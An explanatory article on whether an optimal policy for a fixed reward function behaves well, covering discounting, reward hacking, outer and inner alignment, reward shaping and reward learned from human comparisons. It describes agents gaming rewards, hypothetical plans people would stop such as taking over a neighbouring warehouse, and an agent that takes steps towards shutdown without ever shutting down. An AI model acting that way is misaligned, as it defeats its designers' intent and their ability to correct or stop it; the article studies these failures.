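# Would a superintelligent optimiser of a given reward function behave well? Local reward and optimal long-horizon policies

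## What the question asks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is just a number that a rule assigns to what the system does, usually at each step. The designer writes this rule or derives it from people's judgements. The learning procedure then adjusts the system so that high totals become more frequent. Developers have used the method for game-playing programs and robot controllers, and now use it to train the language models behind chatbots and software agents.

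The question is whether the people who wrote a fixed reward function would be content with the behaviour of a superintelligent agent that found the best long-run plan for it. Such an agent would be far better than any human at finding plans. Designers tend to picture behaviour one step at a time when they choose a reward, but the learning procedure favours whole courses of action with a high total reward. The course with the highest total may contain steps that nobody pictured. A weak learner may never find that course, but the superintelligent agent is assumed to find it.

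### An agent, its reward and its return

A robot that carries parcels between two rooms of a warehouse, a store and a loading bay, is an example of an *agent*, the part of a system that chooses. The rooms and parcels are its *environment*. At each moment the environment is in some *state*, which here consists of the room the robot is in and whether it holds a parcel. The robot then takes an *action*: it lifts a parcel, puts one down, or crosses to the other room. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to a state, action or outcome. This robot's designer chose one that gives 1 whenever the robot puts a parcel down in the bay and 0 for everything else. This setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP) because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

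A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The designer has in mind a policy that repeats four steps: lift a parcel in the store, cross to the bay, put the parcel down, and cross back. The rewards for these steps are 0, 0, 1 and 0, repeated for as long as the robot runs.

To compare one policy with another, the designer needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards. That figure is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually discounted. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return from that step onward is

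Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Chance may play a part in what the environment does, or in what the policy does, so the quantity to maximise is an average. For a policy π, the expected discounted return is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that could happen while the agent follows π. With γ below 1 and rewards that stay within bounds, the sum is finite even if the agent runs for ever. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives γ a second reading, as the assumption that at each step the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending. The choice of γ also fixes how far ahead the agent effectively plans, from the next reward alone at γ = 0 to the distant future as γ approaches 1.

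Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts empty-handed in the store. Its first reward is delayed by two steps, so it counts for 0.81, and another follows every four steps. The total is 0.81 / (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.36. This is the *value* of the starting state under the designer's policy. A state's value is the return expected from that state onward, as opposed to the reward received in it. The two can differ greatly. Lifting a parcel in the store brings a reward of 0, but every later delivery depends on it.

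The same vocabulary applies to language models, but older and newer kinds of training differ greatly in the number of steps per episode. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on human preferences as a degenerate case in which the model receives one prompt, writes one response, and the episode ends, so the return equals the reward. A model that searches the web or operates software acts over many steps and sees only part of the environment's state, and its training objective is a discounted sum like the one above. Designers can reward progress along the way, but they don't have to. In the setup of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent alternates between its own outputs and the environment's replies, and receives one reward when the interaction ends. Every token (a word or a piece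 of one) before the last has a reward of zero, so it contributes to the return only through what it leads to.

### The optimal policy

An *optimal policy* is a policy whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Several policies may tie. In the warehouse one can find the optimum by hand, with an equation that holds in any MDP. Write V(s) for the value of state s under an optimal policy, R(s, a) for the reward that action a brings in that state, and s′ for the state that comes next. Then

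V(s) = maxₐ ( R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] )

The value of a state equals the immediate reward from the best action there, plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Textbooks call this the Bellman optimality equation.

When the robot has just put a parcel down in the bay, it can cross back to the store for another, as the designer intended. That choice is worth 3.84 if the robot acts optimally from then on. It can also lift the same parcel and put it down again for another point, which the reward function does not penalise. That choice is worth 4.74. The optimal policy is therefore to carry one parcel to the bay and then lift and drop it for ever, earning a point every second step. This raises the value of the starting state from 2.36 to 4.26. No policy does better, since the robot must lift a parcel before each put-down.

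This is easy with four states. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that one can compute an exact optimal policy when one knows how the environment responds to each action and there are few enough states and actions to list. Outside toy problems, at least one of these conditions usually fails. Backgammon's rules are easy to write down, but the game has roughly 10²⁰ positions, too many to work through one by one. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings faces a harder problem, because it must track the probability of each possible state of the world and plan over those probabilities. The same overview calls solving that problem exactly "wildly intractable".

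The optimal policy is an idealisation. It describes what an agent would do with unlimited search and full knowledge of how its environment works. No physical system, however intelligent, will have either in a world as large as the real one. A superintelligent optimiser would at most come much closer to the ideal than any earlier agent. Theorists still study the ideal because the environment, the reward function and γ determine the set of optimal policies, so they don't need to guess how engineers built the system or what it learned first.

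### Three questions in one

The question of whether an optimiser of some reward "would behave well" can mean at least three things, and people often argue because they are answering different ones.

The question is whether the policy that maximises this reward is good. The reward function, the environment and γ determine the best policy, regardless of training, and people can then judge it. The warehouse robot's best policy is not good. The designer wants fresh parcels in the bay, which is the *true reward*, but the agent receives an imperfect score, the *proxy reward*, that counts put-downs. The lift-and-drop routine is a small example of *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. This case is easy to repair, because rewarding only a parcel's first arrival makes the four-step round optimal. It is much less clear that anyone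 can do the same for a reward that applies to the real world, where there is no obvious end to the plans the designer has not imagined.

Training may not produce the optimal policy, because a learning procedure strengthens behaviour that has already earned reward. If the robot happens always to leave the bay after a delivery, it never discovers that a second lift earns more reward. Training may then settle on the intended delivery round, and the robot behaves well even though the optimal policy is bad. Training can also produce bad behaviour when the reward function is sound. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes for a reward of 1 on reaching a door, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the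 same reward in those mazes, so an agent later placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors may head for the red objects just as skilfully.

There is also a more formal reason to distinguish the optimal policy from the one training finds. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a Bayesian model of learning in which, at a given amount of data, a simpler policy can be favoured over the optimal one despite having higher *regret*, the amount by which a policy's expected return falls short of the optimum. A system may therefore miss the optimal policy for reasons other than too little computation or a poor learning algorithm. In one of the paper's training runs, the optimal policy was to seek a piece of cheese, but stopping the run partway would have produced an agent that did something else.

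Would an agent close to the optimal policy be nearly as good? "Close" usually means close in return, and return can be a poor guide to harm. Under the repaired reward, the honest round is optimal. If there were a second route to the bay, one step longer and through the staff canteen, the optimal policy would never use it. A robot that took it on one delivery in a hundred would lose only about 0.3 per cent of its return, but it would run into people at lunch. The reward function has no term for people, so the optimal policy avoids them only because the other route is shorter. A policy that falls short of the optimum can also behave better than the optimal one. Under the original, faulty reward, the honest round earns only about 55 per cent of what lifting and dropping would, but it is the behaviour the designer wanted. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the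 Regret Landscape*, where alignment research has theoretical guarantees at all, they rest on the assumptions that training comes near enough to an optimal policy and that this policy is safe. Such a guarantee needs a favourable answer to all three questions.

The same divisions appear in work from outside this tradition. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) observe that AI systems can get better at achieving the goals people give them without getting better at doing what people want. They propose replacing the single objective with a collection of specific requirements and asking whether success on the requirements used in training extends to new ones. On their account, two difficulties remain open. One is choosing requirements that capture the intention, which resembles finding a reward whose optimum is good. The other is knowing when learning will carry over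 to new requirements, which is a problem about training.

### Outer and inner alignment

Much of the literature uses the term "outer alignment" when discussing whether the optimum is good. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) asks whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise the given reward. More precisely, he calls an objective *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that performs optimally on it is at least trying to do what we want.

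"Every" in that wording means that the objective fails if even one policy with maximal return is harmful, however many others are harmless. "At least trying" allows for honest mistakes. In a later post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger adds that optimal performance means performance in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, and that in reinforcement learning one can take this to mean following the optimal policy of the MDP the model actually experiences. He grants that practical training never reaches this limit. He still cares about the optimum because a stronger system optimises its objective harder, and an objective that works well at today's level of capability may then stop tracking what people want. An objective that holds up at the optimum at least does not fail at that extreme. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely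 Hard* (2023) summarises an essay in which Alex Turner objects to the whole approach of perfecting an objective and then getting a system to care only about it.

Outer alignment is about whether the objective matches what its designers intend. Inner alignment is about whether the model pursues that objective. Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment for trained models that themselves search for plans.

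A model can satisfy both and still do damage through incompetence, so *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* has a separate term, capability robustness, for pursuing an objective well in unfamiliar conditions. Other papers divide alignment differently. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), which works mainly with classifiers such as a system that diagnoses pneumonia, distinguishes external from internal alignment. Its external alignment requires the trained model, together with a rule for turning its outputs into decisions, to maximise the human's expected utility. This condition applies to the finished system, whereas Hubinger's outer alignment applies to a hypothetical optimum.

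### The main views

Some researchers think that maximising a well-chosen reward is enough to produce capable and acceptable behaviour. Others argue that an optimal agent would take control of the process that produces its reward. A broader claim is that almost any reward for outcomes in the world becomes dangerous when fully optimised, whichever outcome it rewards. Sceptics of both arguments reply that we can learn little from optimal policies about the systems that training actually produces. Other researchers would shorten the agent's planning horizon so that distant consequences don't influence its choices. Others argue for optimising less hard, because they think errors in a reward function do more damage as optimisation increases.

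## When rewarding each step leads to a different long-run plan

The lift-and-drop robot went wrong because its designer rewarded the wrong event. An agent's best long-run plan can also differ from what the designer intended when each reward looks sensible on its own. Whether it does depends a good deal on how much weight distant rewards carry and whether the designer has added rewards for progress towards a goal.

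### The planning horizon

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step by doing the work its designer intended. It can also drop that work for a plan that takes n steps, during which it earns nothing. With probability p the plan succeeds, and the agent then earns R per step forever. Otherwise it earns nothing from then on, perhaps because people switch it off. The same calculation applies whether the designer would welcome the plan, such as building a conveyor belt, or would stop it at once, such as taking over the warehouse next door.

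Honest work has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The plan has an expected return of pRγⁿ/(1 − γ), because its first reward arrives after n steps of discounting. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears on both sides, so the plan is optimal when

pRγⁿ > 1

Working for a while before starting the plan is never better than both starting immediately and working forever, since its return is a weighted average of theirs. An optimal agent that starts the plan also has no reason to abandon it halfway, because each completed step leaves fewer unrewarded ones ahead and so makes the plan more attractive.

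Suppose a plan takes 100 steps, is certain to succeed, and then yields ten times the per-step reward of honest work (n = 100, R = 10, p = 1). At γ = 0.97 the left side is about 0.48, so the agent works honestly. At γ = 0.99 it is about 3.66, so the agent follows the plan. The reward function and the environment are the same in both cases, but the agent's behaviour switches at γ ≈ 0.977. If we read γ as the chance that the interaction continues after each step, an agent with γ = 0.97 has less than a 5 per cent chance of still being active when the plan starts to yield its reward, compared with 37 per cent for an agent with γ = 0.99.

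Uncertainty about success moves the switching point. The table gives pRγⁿ for the same plan, which is optimal wherever this value exceeds 1.

| γ | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 3.66 | 1.83 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 9.05 | 4.52 | 1.81 | 0.45 |

With a one-in-five chance of success, an agent with γ = 0.99 keeps working and one with γ = 0.999 tries the plan. With a one-in-twenty chance, pR is only 0.5 and no discount factor makes the plan worthwhile, so a more patient agent is not always more reckless. If a failed agent could go back to honest work, the condition would become γⁿ(pR + 1 − p) > 1. At γ = 0.99, the chance of success needed to justify the plan would fall from 27 to 19 per cent, and a patient enough agent would try the plan at any nonzero chance of success.

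Greater intelligence doesn't change γ, which is part of the objective the designer sets, but it does affect the other quantities. For an optimal policy, n is the length of the quickest such plan that exists, which may be much shorter than the quickest one the designer can think of. At γ = 0.97, the certain plan above is worth starting if it can be done in 75 steps, but not if it takes 100. So a designer who has seen a weaker agent work honestly at γ = 0.97 can't conclude that a much stronger one would do the same with the same reward. Some researchers still see a short training horizon as a safeguard, because a small enough γ makes any given distant payoff negligible.

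### Blackwell optimality

In the example, the agent's choice changes once as γ rises and then stays the same. David Blackwell showed more generally in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) that if there are finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is optimal for every γ between some threshold γ₀ and 1. People now call such a policy *Blackwell optimal*.

This holds because a fixed policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two different ratios of that kind can cross only finitely often. Since only finitely many policies pick one action for each state, there is a last crossing, beyond which the optimal policy no longer changes. For the plan that is certain to succeed, γ₀ is about 0.977 and following the plan is Blackwell optimal. When p is 0.05, honest work is Blackwell optimal.

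At γ = 1 the sum of rewards over an endless run is usually infinite, so theorists often compare policies by their average reward per step. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible average, but a policy can have the highest average without being Blackwell optimal. If p is 0.1, for example, the plan and honest work both have an expected long-run average of exactly 1, because the plan's 100 unpaid steps don't affect an average over an infinite run. Those steps do lower the plan's expected discounted reward at every γ below 1, so only honest work is Blackwell optimal.

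Blackwell optimality defines precisely "what a sufficiently patient agent would do". But designers can't choose one value of γ that is high enough for every environment, because the threshold γ₀ depends on the environment. If the same tenfold payoff took 10,000 steps to reach, the optimal plan would switch at a γ of about 0.9998. An environment with ever longer plans may have no threshold at all, which is why Blackwell's result requires a finite number of states.

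### Rewards for progress

Distant rewards are hard to learn from. An agent that acts more or less at random may never reach the goal and so never receive the reward for it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back. The reward was sensible for each step, but it let the agent collect reward indefinitely by circling.

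Klassen's (2016) course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with four positions in a row and a goal to the right of the last. Every step has a reward of −1, except that the step into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight to the goal from the far end earns a total of 97. Now add 3 for each step to the right that stops short of the goal. Going straight there now earns 106, but an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring positions earns 2 going right and loses 1 going left. It gains 1 on every round trip, so it can exceed any finite total by continuing. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step to the left, the agent earns 2 going right and loses 4 going left, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

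Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′ the quantity

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies stay the same. To see why, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

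(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. When γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The agent can't choose its starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies is unchanged. As Klassen points out, this applies to near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. A policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount before and after the change.

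Under this rule, an agent gains nothing overall by going round a loop. Without discounting, the changes in potential around the loop sum to zero because the agent ends where it began. With discounting, a loop of k steps that starts and ends in s adds γᵏΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. But the extra rewards after the loop add up to −γᵏΦ(s), so the total is −Φ(s), the same as for an agent that never went round.

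If an episode stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero and may make the shaping favour one ending over another, so the designer should set the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end. A flat bonus for every step raises all returns equally in a task that never ends, but if the agent's actions affect when the task ends, the bonus gives the agent a reason to delay the end.

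Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, potential differences are the only additions that are safe without further knowledge of the environment. Any other addition can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended this result by characterising all reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

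A poor potential can therefore slow learning down without changing what the best plan is. Many learning algorithms start with a guess at the return each action will bring and update it as they learn. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner whose initial guesses come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Choosing a potential is in effect choosing where the learner's estimates start. The best choice is the value function itself, but a rough guess will do. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a square grid in which each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of squares left to travel, divided by 0.8.

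### Treating means as ends

Many reward functions include rewards for progress that are never subtracted later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when such rewards reflect a state's instrumental value rather than anything people want for its own sake. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she likes vegetables or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will keep serving her food she doesn't enjoy.

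They use the average reward per step to rank policies, so their agent is as patient as possible. Since total reward over an endless run would be infinite, they measure value against the best achievable average, which they write r*. The value V*(s) is the expected sum, from a start in s, of each reward minus r*, taken in the limit as γ approaches 1. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, for some positive c and some k,

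c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the true reward and β, the degree of conflation, lies above 0 and at most at 1. The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't affect which policy has the highest average. What matters is that the proxy is a blend of the two functions, with a share β of value.

Their example has three states. In the *common state* the true reward is 0. Each time the agent tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, where the reward is a large number M. After the terminal goal it always returns to the common state. The best policy is to move whenever possible. A policy that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there for ever gets an average reward of −1. No policy can do worse, so Marklund and colleagues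 call this outcome severe misalignment.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. One round then takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one at each goal. It earns 99, so r* is 99/102, or about 0.97 per step. The instrumental goal has a low reward but almost as much value as the terminal goal, because the long wait is over and the large reward is one step away. The figures below set the value of the common state to 0.

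| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The proxy in the last column is 95 per cent true reward and still makes the terminal goal far more rewarding than anything else. But an agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets 3.90 per step, while one that follows the intended cycle averages only about 1.02 because it spends 98 per cent of its time in the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal therefore maximises the proxy, although it is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

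With these numbers, the optimal policy switches abruptly when β passes a threshold just over 0.02, from the intended policy to staying at the instrumental goal for good. Marklund and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the agent spends in each state, and the possible points form a triangle. Average reward is a linear function of those shares, so its maximum is always at a corner. The three corners are the intended policy, remaining in the common state, and staying at the instrumental goal. When the terminal goal is hard to revisit, the triangle is very flat, and a slight change in the reward is enough to move the maximum from one corner to another.

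Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises the claim within this example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses the conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which are stricter than necessary. With M = 100, they cover only values of β above 0.3, about fifteen times the value at which the agent actually switches.

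How much value the proxy must contain before the bad policy becomes optimal depends heavily on the environment. If the agent could leave the common state half the time it tried (ε = 0.5, with M still at 100), the proxy would have to be about 58 per cent value. Marklund and colleagues say an environment is fragile to a small share of value in the proxy when it has both highly rewarding states that the agent can't visit often and states of high value but well-below-average reward that it can.

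The optimal policy also depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. With the proxy in the table and γ = 0.9, the optimal policy moves on from the instrumental goal, because a reward of 99.95 on the next step outweighs a small continuing reward of 3.90. At γ = 0.99 it stays there for ever. The switch comes at about γ = 0.97, so in this example the same flawed reward is harmless below that value and as bad as possible above it.

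### How human comparisons produce the error

A designer could introduce conflation by hand, as Randløv and Alstrøm in effect did with their bicycle. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with reward functions that a system learns from people's choices. In the standard method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, a person sees two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A learning algorithm then fits a reward function to these choices, on the assumption that the person adds up the rewards within each stretch and that the probability of picking one depends on the difference between the sums.

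People don't seem to judge short paths only by the total reward along them. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot on a grid with a treasure in one corner and no reward anywhere else. Two short paths that both end before the treasure each have a total reward of zero, so the standard model predicts that a person will be indifferent between them. But a person would pick the path that heads towards the treasure. Marklund and colleagues therefore model the person as adding the value of the final state to the rewards along the way.

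When the person compares single steps that begin in the same state s and end in different states, s₁ and s₂, the reward in s is common to both, so the choice depends only on V(s₁) − V(s₂). The algorithm assumes that people respond to reward alone, so it attributes the whole difference to r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂). By the second theorem, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

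According to the third theorem, maximising the learned reward in the three-state example always produces the worst policy if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. With M = 100, staying at the instrumental goal earns 97.06 per step under the learned reward, while going round earns about 1.9. More data would not help, since the theorem already assumes unlimited data. The error comes entirely from the algorithm's assumption about what the choices mean, as the person in the model correctly judges which states are promising. With longer stretches of behaviour, the method would learn a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too, but the second theorem covers only single steps.

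Trained agents provide some evidence. Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari video games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows high learned reward as the agent climbs, which Marklund and colleagues take to suggest conflation. That reading seems reasonable, but nobody measured a β. Marklund and colleagues also warn against explaining every stuck agent this way. In *Private Eye*, another of the games, an agent paced below a window where a suspect was hiding and sometimes jumped and missed. They attribute this to a different fault, a reward for nearly catching the suspect.

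The other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder might learn to reward short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion, because good therapists begin with those. Since a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, the policy that maximises the learned reward could be to repeat the short exercises indefinitely. A similar problem arises with shutdown. If people ultimately want an agent to shut down, then steps towards shutdown have high value, and a conflated reward would be high for those steps too. The agent would get the most reward by continuing to take such steps without ever shutting down. This differs from the familiar argument that an agent will resist shutdown because it needs to be running to achieve almost anything else.

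How far these results apply to real systems is an open question. Marklund and colleagues prove the first and third theorems only for a single example, which they built to show the problem, and they leave a general theorem to future work. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V*, but they expect people's anticipation of future reward to influence learned rewards heavily. Still, the example refutes the idea that rewarding what people regard as progress will at worst make an agent act as a person would.

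### Adding value without changing the goal

Ng and colleagues showed that a designer can add rewards based on any potential, including V*, without changing the optimal policy. Marklund and colleagues showed that mixing a little V* into the reward can make the worst policy optimal. Both results hold because they concern different additions. A potential-based reward adds the change in value from one state to the next, whereas a conflated reward adds the value of the current state at every step the agent spends there.

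If we use V* as the potential in the three-state example, with no discounting, the agent receives an extra 97.06 for reaching the instrumental goal and 1.97 for going on to the terminal goal. It loses 99.03 on returning to the common state, so the extras add up to zero over a round. Staying at the instrumental goal brings no extra reward because the potential doesn't change. When we add the true reward to these extras, moving has an expected immediate reward of 0.97 in each of the three states, while staying brings 0 in the common state and −1 at the instrumental goal. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore follow the best long-run plan, but only because someone had already worked out V*, which is the hard part of the problem.

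Human comparisons do contain the information needed for the safe version. When two steps start from the same state s, a reward of V(s′) for reaching s′ predicts exactly the same choices as a reward of V(s′) − V(s), because V(s) is the same for both steps and cancels. Yet maximising the first reward can be disastrous. The second is a pure difference in potential, so it favours no policy over any other in the long run. An algorithm that allows reward to depend only on the state reached can't represent the second, so it learns the first.

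One possible solution would be to learn the *optimal advantage*, which measures how good each action is compared with the best available one. Marklund and colleagues report that Bradley Knox and colleagues (2024) found that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies. But when the learned function only approximated it, agents that maximised that function did poorly in a set of tasks with definite endings. Under the shaping theorem, an error in Φ doesn't change the optimal policies because it is added once and subtracted once. Errors in a learned advantage aren't paired in this way, so they need not cancel around a loop, and an agent that searches well enough may find a loop where they add up.

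Marklund and Van Roy proposed another remedy in 2024, which Van Roy describes in his lecture notes. It keeps the more realistic model of human choice and fits two functions to the data, one for reward and one for value. The agent then maximises only the reward function. This removes the mistaken assumption behind the second theorem, but the fit would have to separate reward from value very precisely. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent would still stay at the instrumental goal for ever if the reward function contained 3 per cent of value.

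## The view that a well-chosen reward is enough

The failures described so far came from particular rewards, and better rewards would have prevented some of them. Designers might therefore still get capable and acceptable agents by maximising a well-chosen reward. The best-known defenders of this view are the reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver. The evidence for their claim about intelligence is much stronger than the evidence for their more cautious claim about behaviour.

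### Reward as a source of intelligence

In 2004 Sutton put forward the *reward hypothesis*. In the version that Taha quotes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, we can understand "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If this is true, then for anything a designer wants an agent to achieve, there is a reward function whose maximisation amounts to achieving it, but finding that function is a separate problem.

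Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), arguing that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", a phrase Sutton repeats in his lecture slides. They argue that even a simple goal can take many skills to achieve in a complicated environment. A robot that earned one point for every parcel delivered in a real city would have to read addresses, plan routes, get past locked doors and talk to people. Nobody would need to reward those skills separately, because each of them increases the number of deliveries.

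There is good evidence that reward can produce abilities that nobody taught. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) cite AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play both games. But both programs had an exact reward, because a proof checker or the rules of the game determined whether they had succeeded. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing agents never progressed to open-ended problems, where the right reward is much less clear.

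This doesn't establish whether the resulting behaviour is good. An agent that turned the whole Earth into paperclips would need extraordinary abilities, and a reward for paperclips might well produce them. If reward is enough for intelligence, getting the reward right matters more, because a more capable agent will find more of the reward's faults.

### Rewards from measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton propose steering such agents with *grounded* rewards, which come from the actual consequences of an agent's actions. They object to rewards based on human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained on prejudgement can't learn a better strategy than its raters can appreciate. With grounded rewards, people who had eaten a cake would report whether it was tasty, rather than an expert scoring the recipe in advance.

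Rewarding measured results would avoid the error that Marklund and colleagues found in rewards learned from human comparisons. Someone who rates a plan in advance has to guess where it leads, and the guess ends up in the reward. However, many things that are easy to measure are means to something else. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as the reward for a language tutor, and a mix of resting heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant. Most people who learn Spanish want to speak it, and an exam result is only a sign that they can.

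Silver and Sutton grant that a single measured signal doesn't seem enough to make an agent do whatever its user wants, so they propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. It would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output one number. If the user asked to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and those reports would gradually adjust how the network selects and combines the signals. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals below it. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

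Silver and Sutton also use this arrangement to answer the paperclip example. They argue that people would show concern, and the reward function would change, before paperclip production had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games them. They add that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (*Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup*, Fortune, 2026).

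### When a goal fits a reward

The proposal assumes that a good reward function exists for the user's feedback to move towards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which one exists. It treats a goal as a ranking of *histories*, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent could go through. Chance affects which history occurs, so the ranking has to cover probability distributions over histories, called *prospects*.

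A reward function is *Markov* if it depends only on the most recent step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal's ranking of outcomes satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one ranks higher or they rank equally |
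| Transitivity | If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C ranks equal to B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step |

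When all five hold, there is a reward r(t) for each step t and a discount γ(t), such that the worth u of a history that starts with t and continues as h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Reasonable goals can violate the axioms, even though the axioms look mild. For example, someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared, rather than that they are equally good, violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

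Goals that put a limit on an average violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, but an autonomous taxi with made-up numbers can also illustrate it. Suppose the taxi's designer wants the highest average fares while keeping average energy use within an allowance. Any plan that exceeds the allowance ranks below every plan that keeps to it. On each trip the taxi has three options. A careful route earns 4 and uses exactly the allowance, a fast route earns 10 and uses one unit more than the allowance, and waiting earns nothing and uses one unit less. The careful route ranks above the fast one because the fast one exceeds the allowance.

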